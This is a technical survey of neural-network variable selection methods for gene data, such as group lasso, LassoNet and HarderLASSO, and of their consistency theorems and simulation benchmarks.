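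The function f(x) = uwx, with one input of mean square 1, shows both problems. If the true coefficient is 1, the excess error is (uw − 1)², which is zero all along the curve uw = 1, so (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are equally correct. If the true coefficient is 0, the excess error is (uw)², which is zero whenever u = 0 or w = 0. The point (0.1, 0.1) is then a distance d = 0.1 from the nearest correct pair, but its excess error is only d⁴ = 0.0001. At u = w = 0 every second derivative of this error is zero, so the usual quadratic approximation doesn't show how the error grows away from that point.

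When a network has a spare neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, the neuron's incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output, including large weights on irrelevant genes. Many weight vectors therefore compute exactly the right function but fail the definition of selection consistency, and only the penalty can move the fit away from them.

### Evading a first-layer penalty

In a ReLU network, a group lasso on the weights leaving each input is ineffective for selecting inputs if later layers are unpenalised, because rescaling the weights can shrink the penalty without changing the function. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the weights leaving the first input are 2 and −1, with length 2.24, and those leaving the second are −1 and 3, with length 3.16, so the group penalty is 5.40λ. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 100 and multiplying the output weights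 by 100 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the penalty to 0.054λ.

For the gene data, a large enough network can fit all 300 responses perfectly using all 1,000 genes. Shrinking its first layer and enlarging later layers to compensate can then bring its penalised error as close to zero as one likes. No choice of weights makes this error exactly zero, because the penalty is zero only when the first layer is all zeros, and the network then predicts a constant. The objective therefore has no global minimiser, and its value does not indicate which genes matter. Smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) lack the exact rescaling symmetry, but they are nearly linear for small inputs, so a deep network can still shrink its first layer and make up for most of the change in later layers.

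*GRIP2* (2026), which describes a method for selecting inputs with neural networks, warns of this problem and adds an L2 penalty on all the later layers. There are three main remedies:

- **Fix the output weights.** In a network with one hidden layer, each output weight can be set to 1 or −1 and its size moved into the incoming weights. This excludes no function. Without biases, an L1 penalty on the first layer then equals the path norm, which rescaling cannot change.
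- **Normalise or limit the later layers.** If each later layer has a fixed length, the first layer has to carry the overall scale. If the later weights merely have an upper limit, training can still gain by pushing them towards it, but only by a bounded factor.
- **Penalise every layer.** Shrinking the first layer then has a cost elsewhere.

The third remedy changes the form of the penalty. Take a neuron with one input, incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, and let the penalty be λ|w| + (μ/2)a². For a fixed product θ = aw, the smallest possible penalty is

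1.5 · μ^(1/3) · (λ|θ|)^(2/3)

This is the same non-convex 2/3 power that comes from writing a weight as three factors. The resulting penalty depends on both λ and μ, so reducing μ by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times weaker even if λ stays the same.

### Group lasso followed by adaptive group lasso

Dinh and Ho proved selection consistency for a method with two fits. Let vₖ be the vector of all weights leaving input k. The first fit is a group lasso, which minimises

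(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖

over all the network's weights and biases. The second fit uses the resulting estimates v̂ₖ to set a separate penalty for each input, as Zou's adaptive lasso does for each coefficient. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ζ Σₖ ‖vₖ‖ / ‖v̂ₖ‖^γ

where ζ is the new penalty strength and γ is any positive number. Neither fit penalises the later layers, but all weights must lie between −A and A for some fixed A, which limits evasion.

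The theorem covers feedforward networks, convolutional networks and many residual networks, whose layers also pass their inputs forward unchanged. The activation functions must be analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. Tanh is analytic, but the ReLU is not, because of its kink at zero. In the proof, analyticity ensures that two networks that agree on a region of inputs agree everywhere, so a network with the lowest possible expected error must compute the true function. It also makes the expected error an analytic function of the weights, so Łojasiewicz's inequality limits how flat the error can be near its minimum.

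The argument runs as follows, where H is the set of all weight vectors that compute the true function:

1. In every member of H, the weights leaving a relevant input have at least some fixed length c₀. Otherwise, since the weights lie in a closed and bounded box, some member of H would have no weights at all on a relevant input, and its output could not depend on that input.
2. By Łojasiewicz's inequality, a weight vector at distance d from H has an excess error of at least c·d^ν, for some positive c and ν. The usual quadratic case is ν = 2, and the example with uw has ν = 4. Since the first fit has a small excess error in large samples, its weights must lie close to H.
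3. Setting the weights of all irrelevant inputs to zero turns any member of H into another member with a smaller or equal penalty. If λ shrinks slowly enough, the first fit therefore has small weights on irrelevant inputs. With λ proportional to n^(−1/4), their length is at most a constant times (log(n)/n)^(1/(4(ν−1))).
4. Suppose the second fit gives an irrelevant input weights of length ℓ > 0. Setting them to zero raises the error by at most Mℓ, for some constant M, and lowers the penalty by ζℓ/‖v̂ₖ‖^γ. As ‖v̂ₖ‖ shrinks, the saving eventually exceeds the cost, so a minimiser must have ℓ = 0.

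For step 4 to work, ζ must tend to zero, so that relevant inputs are kept, but more slowly than n^(−γ/(4(ν−1))). The procedure then finds exactly the relevant inputs with probability tending to one. It needs no counterpart of the irrepresentable condition, as Zou's adaptive lasso avoids that condition in linear models.

Measuring the distance to a set, rather than to one true weight vector, also lets the trained network be larger than the true one. Dinh and Ho's earlier paper, *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), covered only tanh networks with one hidden layer and exactly the right number of neurons. For these networks, H is finite because only reorderings and sign flips preserve the function. The error also has positive curvature in every direction at each member of H, which gives ν = 2. Neither property holds if the network has even one extra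 neuron.

The theorem for deep networks gives no sample size. Its constants depend on the network, and nobody knows ν for a realistic one. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound in step 3 takes about 16 times as much data if ν = 2 and about 4,096 times as much if ν = 4. The theorem also keeps the network and the number of inputs fixed while n grows, which is far from the case of 1,000 genes and 300 patients. Dinh and Ho give the search for cancer genes as an example where a theorem for many more inputs than samples would be desirable. They also leave the extension to non-analytic networks, including those with ReLU, for later work.

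### What is known about plain group lasso

Steps 1 to 3, which concern only the first fit, show that the group lasso separates the inputs in large samples, because the weights of relevant inputs keep a minimum length while those of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero. Dropping every input whose weights fall below a suitable cut-off would therefore select the right set. The proof does not show that the group lasso itself produces exact zeros. Removing an irrelevant input lowers the penalty by only λℓ but may raise the loss by up to Mℓ, and because λ tends to zero, the possible rise in loss eventually exceeds the reduction in penalty.

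Plain group lasso fails for some networks. Dinh and Ho's class includes linear networks, such as f(x) = w(v·x), which has a single hidden unit and no activation function. The weight w has no penalty, so the minimiser sets it to its limit, A or −A, to make v as small as possible. The problem then reduces to an ordinary lasso on the coefficients wv with penalty strength λ/A. In Zhao and Yu's example with three correlated inputs, no choice of λ therefore reliably excludes the irrelevant input.

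It is not known whether the same failure occurs in tanh networks. Dinh and Ho say that a rigorous answer needs a deeper understanding of the estimator. In their simulations, the group lasso never found the exact set of relevant inputs in 100 runs, but they chose λ to predict well, which makes the linear lasso keep too many inputs as well.

### An L1 penalty on a ReLU network

Li, Wang and Ding (2023), in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*, proved a theorem for the ReLU that states how the required sample size depends on the number of inputs. The responses come from a network with one hidden layer of r neurons:

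yᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) + ξᵢ

Each aⱼ is 1 or −1, the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the mean square of the errors ξᵢ is at most σ². The true network has s non-zero incoming weights in total. The method picks the network with the smallest sum of absolute incoming weights among all networks of this form whose mean squared error on the sample is at most σ². Because the output weights can only be 1 or −1, they cannot grow to compensate for shrinking the incoming weights to lower the penalty.

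The main assumption is that no two neurons point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. For every pair of neurons j and k,

|wⱼ·wₖ| / (‖wⱼ‖‖wₖ‖) ≤ 1/r^ω

for some constant ω > 0. The left side is the size of the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. With ω = 1 and ten neurons, the angle must lie between 84 and 96 degrees. A smaller ω allows closer neurons. The proof compares high powers of the cosines, which are small even when the cosines themselves are not, but a smaller ω requires higher powers and worsens the constants.

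The condition excludes exact linear functions built from opposite neurons, such as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), and a simple example shows why. The function x₁ + x₂ equals

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

and also

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

In both versions, the absolute values of the incoming weights sum to 4, so the L1 norm does not distinguish them. But both use the same two inputs, which suggests that finding the relevant inputs may need weaker conditions than finding the weights.

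With limits on the size of each wⱼ and bⱼ, Li and colleagues proved that if

n > c₂ · s³r¹³ · log⁴(p/δ) and σ < c₃/r

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate has the correct output signs, and its incoming weights and biases lie within c₁σ of the true ones after a suitable reordering of the neurons. The numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Without noise, the recovery is exact.

The proof resembles the one for the lasso's fast rate. The estimate has the smallest L1 norm among the networks that fit well enough, so its errors cannot spread thinly over many irrelevant weights. The angle condition, which takes the place of the restricted eigenvalue condition, ensures that when errors are concentrated on a limited number of weights, any substantial change in the weights also changes the network's outputs.

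The selection step keeps every input whose estimated weights have a length above c₁σ. Since the estimation error is at most c₁σ, no irrelevant input passes this cut-off. All relevant inputs pass if the true weights of each have a length above 2c₁σ. As with the group lasso, the theorem requires this thresholding step and does not show that the weights of irrelevant inputs are exactly zero before thresholding. The analyst does not know c₁ and usually does not know σ either. In practice, Li and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs by the length of their weights and splitting them into two clusters.

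### The required sample size

The number of inputs, p, enters the sample bound only through a logarithm, as in Wainwright's threshold for the linear lasso. Increasing p from a thousand to a million multiplies log⁴(p) by 16. The other factors are much larger. The table shows them for 1,000 genes. It omits the constant and δ, and assumes that every neuron uses all ten relevant genes. The last column is for a variant of the theorem, described below.

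| Neurons (r) | Non-zero weights (s) | s³r¹³ log⁴(p) | s³r³ log⁴(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | 50 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 100 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10¹² |

Even for the smallest of these networks, the bound requires about 150 billion patients. Wainwright's threshold for a linear model with 20 relevant inputs out of 1,000 is about 300 samples. His threshold is sharp, but the network bound is only a sufficient condition, so smaller samples may well be enough. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, 500 samples were usually enough when there was little noise.

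The variant replaces the angle condition with an assumption that the average squared difference between the outputs of the true network and any other network is at least ψ times the squared distance between their weights. This reduces the power of r from 13 to 3, but the bound is then divided by ψ, which may be small.

More data does not improve the accuracy that the theorem guarantees, because c₁σ does not depend on n. In a linear model, the lasso estimates the coefficients more accurately as the sample grows, so it can detect weaker effects. Here, an input whose weights have length below 2c₁σ is not guaranteed to be found, however many patients there are, because the theorem limits only the size of the errors ξᵢ, not their pattern. The errors could equal the difference between the true network and a slightly different one, and the wrong network would then fit the data perfectly. Independent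 random noise averages out over many patients, but the theorem does not use this.

### The objective used in practice

For their experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the constrained problem with

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ))² + λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖₁

and let the output weights aⱼ take any value. This brings back the evasion problem, since dividing wⱼ and bⱼ by 100 and multiplying aⱼ by 100 removes 99% of the penalty. The theorem therefore does not apply to the networks they trained.

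The penalty can still work in practice because training exploits this freedom slowly. For each neuron, consider the quantity

aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² − bⱼ²

Under gradient descent with very small steps, it stays constant without a penalty and grows at a rate of 2λ‖wⱼ‖₁ with the L1 penalty. If λ and the step size are both 0.01 and ‖wⱼ‖₁ stays near 1, it takes about 5,000 steps to grow by 1. Stopping training before the output weights have grown much can produce a sparse first layer, but this sparsity depends on the starting weights and the length of training, not on the global minimiser. Li and colleagues also applied the penalty to the first layer of a deeper network, but they have no theorem for that case.

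### Gates on the inputs

*Neural Network Machine Regression (NNMR)* (Zhang, Zhou and Song, 2026) multiplies each input by a trainable gate, so the deep ReLU network receives α₁x₁, …, αₚxₚ. An L1 penalty with strength λ₁ acts on the gates, and a second penalty pulls the later layers towards the identity matrix so the analyst can remove unneeded ones.

Their main theorem bounds the expected sum of the squared gates of irrelevant inputs. If S is the number of parameters and D the number of hidden layers, the bound is a constant times

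log²(n) · (S·D·log(S)/n + approximation error)

where the approximation error measures how closely a network of this size can match the true function. The irrelevant gates therefore shrink as the data grow, if the network also grows at a suitable rate, but the theorem does not make them exactly zero. For the 50-neuron gene network and 300 patients, S·D·log(S)/n is about 1,800, so the bound becomes informative only with many more patients than weights.

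A corollary gives a threshold τ such that, with probability tending to one, every relevant gate is at least τ in size and every irrelevant gate is at most τ. This threshold depends on how much the expected response changes when a relevant input is left out, and the analyst does not know that change. The training algorithm produces exact zeros by regularly setting small gates to zero, using a cut-off chosen on validation data.

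The proof also has gaps. It assumes that the squared distance to the set of optimal weights is at most a constant times the excess error, which the theorem does not list as a condition. This is the case ν = 2, which fails for the function uwx when the true coefficient is zero. The second penalty also leaves out the weights between the gates and the first hidden layer. Halving a gate and doubling the weights that follow it therefore lowers the L1 penalty and changes nothing else, so rescaling can still evade the penalty. The same rescaling allows an optimal network to have arbitrarily small gates on relevant inputs, but the proof requires those gates to stay above a fixed size. Limiting the first layer's weights would help with both problems, but the theorem does not include such a limit.

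### Other recent theorems

Two further theorems from 2026 let the number of inputs grow with the sample. *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a group lasso on the first layer with a cut-off, as Dinh and Ho's first three steps suggest. Its networks use the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and predict several responses from one shared set of relevant inputs. The objective replaces the squared error with a reward for ordering pairs of patients correctly, so that responses on different scales can be combined. The method is selection consistent for a fixed number of relevant inputs, and the worked example lets the total number of inputs grow like a power of log(n).

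The theorem assumes an inequality like the one in step 2 above, with constants that do not depend on n. Łojasiewicz's inequality guarantees such constants for a fixed network, but here the network gets deeper as n grows, and nothing ensures that the constants stay the same. The worked example is also far from practical sample sizes. For ten relevant inputs and a true function with roughly two bounded derivatives, it sets λ proportional to log(n)⁵/n^(1/12). With a proportionality constant of 1, λ is about 3,750 for 300 patients and does not fall below 1 until there are about 10¹⁵³ patients.

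*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) allows far more inputs, whose number can grow exponentially with a power of n. Its method multiplies the input vector by a square matrix B before passing it to a deep network. One group lasso penalises the columns of B, which correspond to inputs, and another penalises its rows, which correspond to combinations of inputs. An L1 penalty applies to the rest of the network. The activation function is the ReLU raised to a power of at least 2.

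Tan and colleagues define selection consistency as finding the right number of inputs, combinations and non-zero network weights. One condition of their theorem is that if the fitted network keeps unneeded parameters, the penalty on them must exceed a stated amount. This assumes there are no small non-zero weights on irrelevant inputs, which are the hardest errors to rule out by proof. A larger λ makes the condition easier to meet, but the theorem also limits how large λ can be.

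*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the difficulties of gradient-based training by using a second-order version of Stein's identity. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the identity implies that the average of y·xⱼ·xₖ over many patients approaches the average second derivative of the true function with respect to two different inputs j and k. If input j is irrelevant, this derivative is zero for every k, so a nonzero value identifies a relevant input without the need to fit a network. However, these second derivatives are also zero for an input with a purely linear effect, so they cannot detect it on their own. The theorem gives selection consistency for deep networks, under conditions on the first layer's weights, once n exceeds a constant times p² (one million for 1,000 genes) plus a term for the allowed failure probability.

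## Variable selection with neural networks in tests

The selection theorems for networks give little guidance for data sets of a few hundred patients. Simulations can help because the researcher decides which inputs matter and can count how many of them a method finds. The strictest measure is exact recovery, the share of simulated data sets in which a method selects every relevant input and nothing else.

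### LassoNet

Many later tests use LassoNet as a point of comparison. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, added a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output of an ordinary network g:

f(x) = θ·x + g(x)

Training minimises the error plus λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to the constraint

|wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ|

for every weight wⱼₖ from input j to a first-layer neuron k. If θⱼ is zero, all the other weights leaving input j must be zero too, so a lasso penalty on the linear coefficients removes inputs from the whole network. With M = 0 the model is the linear lasso, and with a very large M the constraint has almost no effect. At the default of M = 10, an input with a hidden weight of 1 needs a linear coefficient of only 0.1.

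Each round of training takes a gradient step on the error and then applies a modified soft thresholding to each input. If the gradient step gives a linear coefficient v and hidden weights uₖ, the second step finds the θ and wₖ that minimise

½(v − θ)² + ½ Σₖ (uₖ − wₖ)² + λ|θ|

under the constraint, with λ multiplied by the step size. Suppose that M and this multiplied λ are both 1, v = 0.5 and the hidden weights are 2 and 0.3. Ordinary soft thresholding would set θ to zero, but that would force both hidden weights to zero and cost 2.17. The minimum is 1.56, at θ = 0.75 with hidden weights of 0.75 and 0.3. The large hidden weight has kept the input in the model. This small problem is not convex, but sorting the hidden weights by size leads to its exact solution.

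Software for the linear lasso usually starts with a large λ and an empty model, then lowers λ. Lemhadri and colleagues train LassoNet in the other direction, because they found that starting from an empty model led to local minima with worse predictions. They first train the full network without a penalty, then raise λ by a small percentage at a time, starting each fit from the previous weights, until no inputs remain.

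An early test of LassoNet added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 inputs of a data set on Boston house prices. The test error was lowest with 13 inputs, 12 of which were real. In another test, LassoNet selected 50 inputs from each of six data sets with 77 to 784 inputs. Networks retrained on these inputs were at least as accurate as networks retrained on the inputs selected by three other methods. The margins were often small, such as 88.5% against 87.7% for recordings of spoken letters, and none of the three other methods was a penalised network. Newer methods have beaten LassoNet, most clearly in a large simulation study in *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026).

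A network can also evade LassoNet's penalty in the way described in the previous section, because neither the penalty nor the constraint limits the later layers, and two extra neurons can make up for a smaller θ. This may be one reason LassoNet often keeps too many inputs, though no test here isolates this effect.

### A penalty set by pure noise

HarderLASSO, the method of van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2025), in *Validation-Free Sparse Learning*, prevents this evasion by fixing the length of each later neuron's incoming weight vector at 1. It then penalises every first-layer weight w by λρ(w), where

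ρ(w) = |w| / (1 + |w|^(1−ν))

With ν = 1 this is half the lasso penalty. As ν approaches 0, the penalty on large weights approaches a fixed amount per weight. The method uses ν = 0.1. The penalty on a weight of 0.01 is then about 0.01, as in the lasso, but it is only 1.12 for a weight of 10 and 1.56 for a weight of 100. In the earlier example with coefficients of 3 and 0.4 and λ = 0.5, both penalties set the small coefficient to 0, but the lasso shrinks the large one to 2.5, while this penalty shrinks it only to 2.95.

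The method chooses λ without cross-validation, using a rule called the quantile universal threshold. The rule asks how large λ must be for an all-zero first layer to be a local minimum when the inputs have no effect at all. If the network minimises the square root of the sum of squared errors, that value is

λ₀ = √(m₂m₃…) · maxⱼ |xⱼ·(y − ȳ)| / ‖y − ȳ‖

where ȳ is the average response and m₂, m₃ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers after the first. With one hidden layer, the square root is replaced by 1. The formula is for ReLU networks. An analyst simulates many sets of pure-noise responses, computes λ₀ for each, and sets λ to the value that only 5% of them exceed. The noise level cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so nobody needs to know it.

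For standardised inputs, the fraction is √n times the largest correlation between the response and any input. With 300 patients, 1,000 uncorrelated genes and one hidden layer, λ is about 4.0, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. When the response is pure noise, at least one gene exceeds this correlation in 5% of data sets.

This resembles the lasso rule that λ must exceed the effective noise, but it is much easier to compute for a network because it uses the slope of the error only where the first layer is zero. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the all-zero solution is a local minimum but not necessarily the global one.

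The slope at zero also reflects only linear correlations. If the response depends on |x₂ − x₁| and the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, neither input correlates with the response. The all-zero first layer is then usually a local minimum, even though both inputs matter. Training has to avoid this minimum. Van Cutsem and colleagues start with 27% of the final λ and ν = 0.9, then raise λ and lower ν in stages. Proximal steps in the last stage produce exact zeros, and a final fit without a penalty uses only the selected inputs.

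### Exact recovery as more inputs matter

In the linear test, van Cutsem and colleagues simulated 200 data sets for each number of relevant inputs, from 0 to 25. Each data set had 70 samples and 250 independent Gaussian inputs. The true coefficients were ±1, ±2 or ±3, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With no relevant inputs, the noise-based rule is designed to give the lasso about a 95% chance of exact recovery. As the number of relevant inputs increased, the methods using this rule went from mostly succeeding to mostly failing over a short range. The lasso's limit for these dimensions is about five relevant inputs, according to Wainwright's formula. HarderLASSO had the highest recovery rate and the lowest prediction error.

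The methods that chose λ by cross-validation showed no such clear transition, and each did worse at exact recovery than the same penalty with the noise-based λ. For the lasso, this difference comes only from the choice of λ, because taking the square root of the error changes the λ that gives each solution but not the set of possible solutions. Cross-validation selected too many variables, as the earlier analysis of prediction and selection suggests.

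The nonlinear test used 500 samples, 50 independent Gaussian inputs and the response

y = 10|x₂ − x₁| + 10|x₄ − x₃| + … + noise

with up to 20 relevant inputs. The networks had one hidden layer of 20 neurons. HarderLASSO again came out ahead overall, against LassoNet with a cross-validated λ, an L1-penalised network with the noise-based λ, random forests and boosted trees. This suggests that a network can show the same kind of transition as a linear model. It remains an observation, however. Sardy and colleagues, who use the same rule for linear and related models, state that they do not prove that the transition exists. The test is also far from the gene example, because it has ten samples per input instead of three inputs per sample.

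Depth had a cost in a third simulation, where the response was 10 times | |x₂ − x₁| − |x₄ − x₃| | plus noise. Van Cutsem and colleagues increased the sample size and compared three networks over 500 data sets:

- With one hidden layer of 20 neurons, exact recovery rose quickly, but the prediction error levelled off because the network was too simple for the nested absolute values.
- With two layers of 20 and 10 neurons, recovery also rose quickly and the prediction error kept falling.
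- With three layers of 20, 10 and 5 neurons, recovery needed more data, although predictions nearly caught up in large samples.

The first network finds the right inputs but still predicts poorly, whereas the lasso often predicts well without finding the right inputs. Van Cutsem and colleagues attribute the third network's delay to its extra flexibility. Their rule for λ may also contribute, since it multiplies λ by √10 ≈ 3.2 for the second network and by √50 ≈ 7.1 for the third.

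A different approach adds inputs to a network one at a time. At each stage, it trains the network on the inputs chosen so far, then adds the unused input whose first-layer weights have the largest error gradient. In *ENNS*, Yang, Ganguli and Maiti (2024) showed that this works well at first but becomes less reliable as inputs are added, because those already in the model account for part of the effect of those still missing, and fewer relevant inputs remain to be found. To address this, they repeated the selection on resampled data and combined the results. They proved that the probability of selecting an irrelevant input then tends to zero.

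### Few inputs or accurate predictions

Van Cutsem and colleagues also compared classifiers on 14 real data sets, averaging over 50 random splits into training and test data. The table gives the number of selected inputs and the accuracy for five of the data sets. The linear lasso and LassoNet used cross-validation, and the boosted trees used a separate selection step called Boruta.

| Data set (inputs) | Linear lasso | LassoNet | HarderLASSO | Boosted trees |
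|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aids (23) | 21.2 (86.4%) | 22.1 (87.7%) | 3.2 (88.1%) | 6.6 (88.8%) |
| Dry beans (16) | 16.0 (92.4%) | 16.0 (92.3%) | 5.9 (92.3%) | 13.0 (92.6%) |
| Phone sensors (561) | 555.1 (98.2%) | 560.6 (97.7%) | 8.6 (93.0%) | 61.9 (98.4%) |
| Spoken letters (617) | 615.0 (95.9%) | 617.0 (94.4%) | 15.2 (81.3%) | 98.1 (92.7%) |
| BASEHOCK texts (4,862) | 3,839.9 (97.7%) | 4,247.6 (95.9%) | 13.7 (84.7%) | 54.4 (94.8%) |

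HarderLASSO never selected more than 18 inputs on average. This did not reduce its accuracy on the first two data sets, but on the spoken letters it left accuracy 13 percentage points below LassoNet's. Across all 14 data sets, its accuracy averages 89.1%, compared with 94.2% for LassoNet and the boosted trees. Van Cutsem and colleagues call its accuracy competitive, which is true of some of the data sets but not of these larger ones.

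Nobody knows which inputs are relevant in these data, so a short list of selected inputs may be wrong. The loss of accuracy on the spoken letters suggests that the method dropped useful inputs from that task. The linear lasso averages 94.1% accuracy, so most of these tasks also give little evidence about whether a network can find inputs that a linear model would miss.

### True and false positives

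Li and colleagues tested variable selection on 20 data sets generated by a planted network with 16 neurons. Each data set had 500 training samples and 100 inputs, of which 10 were relevant. The table gives the average numbers of true and false positives. The L1 networks were trained with Li and colleagues' penalty on the first layer.

| Method | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
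| L1 network, one hidden layer | 10.00 / 0.75 | 9.85 / 1.25 | 9.80 / 2.55 | 7.80 / 12.30 |
| L1 network, two hidden layers | 9.75 / 0.75 | 9.85 / 0.65 | 9.10 / 0.45 | 6.95 / 2.50 |
| Group lasso network | 9.35 / 0.10 | 9.80 / 0.65 | 9.45 / 1.00 | 6.35 / 8.50 |
| LassoNet | 10.00 / 66.40 | 10.00 / 59.00 | 9.95 / 41.60 | 5.10 / 8.05 |
| Linear lasso | 8.30 / 10.40 | 9.10 / 10.70 | 9.20 / 13.35 | 6.70 / 8.60 |

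With little noise, the L1 networks selected nearly all the relevant inputs and about one irrelevant one. At σ = 5, the L1 network with one hidden layer selected more irrelevant inputs than relevant ones. LassoNet kept up to 66 of the 90 irrelevant inputs, even though it had a lower prediction error without noise than the one-hidden-layer L1 network (0.51 against 0.67). Li and colleagues also recommend tuning λ for prediction, which lets in extra inputs, but their cut-off on the weights can remove many of them.

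LassoNet also received a poor score for ranking the inputs, 0.63 without noise, where random ordering scores 0.5. Treating all 76 selected inputs as tied gives exactly the same score, so this result does not show whether LassoNet would have dropped the irrelevant inputs first as λ rose.

The L1 penalty worked well on the planted networks, even though the theorem gives only a very weak guarantee for them. Their incoming weights were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the cosine between two neurons' weight vectors was typically about 0.75. With 16 neurons, the theorem's angle condition allows a cosine of at most 0.06 for ω = 1. Cosines near 0.75 require a much smaller ω, which worsens the theorem's constants.

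Zhang and colleagues tested their gating method on 1,000 samples with 200 independent Gaussian inputs. Numbering the inputs from zero, they generated the response as

y = x₀³(x₂² + x₅) − |x₇|cos(x₈) + noise

Over 100 data sets, the method found 88% of the five relevant inputs on average, and 93% of its selections were correct. The problem is hard because x₇ and x₈ together explain only about 0.5% of the variance in the response. A group lasso network found 46% of the relevant inputs, and SHAP, which scores the inputs of an already trained network, found 78%. Zhang and colleagues took the five highest-scoring inputs from each of these two methods, so the comparison tests how well they rank inputs but not whether they can determine how many to keep.

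### Broader benchmarks

In all these simulations, researchers tested their own methods, mostly on small networks with independent inputs. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) tested several lasso-type methods developed by others, along with one of their own. They added extra inputs to 12 real data sets. These were random noise, noisy copies of real inputs, or products of two real inputs. They then ranked all the inputs with each method, kept the top-ranked ones up to the original number of inputs, and trained a new network on those. The table gives each method's average rank by the new network's accuracy when 75% of the inputs were extra (lower is better).

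| Selection method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| Linear lasso | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| Group lasso on the first layer | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive group lasso | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Boosted trees | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

LassoNet did no better than the plain group lasso in any column, and with products it was hardly better than no selection. Even for random noise, the easiest case, boosted trees beat every established lasso-type method. Cherepanova and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Passemiers and colleagues, which found that random forests selected inputs more effectively on synthetic data than methods for interpreting neural networks did. However, ranks can exaggerate small differences. On a particle-physics data set in which 75% of the inputs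 were random, accuracy was 77.8% without selection, 80.9% with LassoNet and 81.4% with Deep Lasso.

Deep Lasso is Cherepanova and colleagues' own method. For each input, it computes the slope of the training error with respect to that input at every sample, then penalises the length of the vector of these slopes. The slopes depend only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function cannot reduce the penalty. With squared error, though, the penalty is zero whenever the network fits the training data perfectly, whichever inputs it uses.

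Luo's simulations come closer to the gene example. They use 7,200 data sets, each with 100 or 300 samples, 50 to 500 inputs, and a correlation between neighbouring inputs of 0, 0.5 or 0.8. Luo's method, SelectPFN, is a transformer network with no L1 penalty. It is trained once on simulated data sets whose relevant inputs are known, and then estimates the probability that each input matters in any new data set.

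The larger version of SelectPFN recovered exactly the right inputs in 21.5% of the data sets, while no competitor did so in more than 1.2%. It also ranked the inputs better, averaging 0.77 on a scale where 1 means every relevant input comes first. LassoNet scored 0.54, the best of the competitors that Luo ran on every data set. LassoNet ranks inputs fairly well compared with other methods, though it often keeps too many. Luo did not test HarderLASSO, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better choice of λ would close. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* found that LassoNet was nearly perfect in one simulated setting but got much worse in four others as the number of inputs grew.

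SelectPFN's results depend on the data used to train it. In one of Luo's designs, two inputs affect the response only through sin(x₃x₄), so neither input correlates with the response. With 800 samples, a version trained without examples of these pure interactions found the two inputs 6% of the time. Adding such examples to the training data raised the rate to 36%, and a larger network reached 52%.

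## Shrinkage, degrees of freedom and inference after selection

Shrinkage bias is one reason penalised networks often keep too many inputs. Shrinkage leaves part of the relevant inputs' effect in the residuals, and the network, like the linear lasso, uses irrelevant inputs to fit that part.

In a linear model, the problem grows with the number of relevant inputs. Suppose the relevant inputs are uncorrelated and have large positive coefficients. Ignoring noise, the irrepresentable condition then implies that an irrelevant input enters the model if its correlations with the relevant ones add up to more than 1 or less than −1. With 300 patients, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06. For 10 relevant genes, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.18 and almost never reaches 1 or −1. For 200 relevant genes, the standard deviation is 0.82, and about 22% of the irrelevant genes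 would enter.

### Concave penalties on groups of weights

Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, replaced the group lasso with penalties that stop growing once an input's weights are large. Under the minimax concave penalty (MCP), an input whose outgoing weights have length t costs

λt − t²/(2a) if t is at most aλ, and aλ²/2 if t is larger

where a is a constant that the analyst fixes. The slope of this penalty starts at λ, as in the group lasso, and falls steadily to zero at t = aλ. A related penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), keeps the slope at λ until t = λ and then lowers it to zero.

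The proximal step in training changes with the penalty. With a = 3 and a threshold of 0.5, MCP sets a group of length 0.4 to zero, shortens a length of 1 to 0.75 and leaves a length of 3 unchanged. The group lasso would change the same lengths to 0, 0.5 and 2.5. Luo and Halabi also put an L2 penalty on all the weights, so that rescaling them cannot get around the first-layer penalty.

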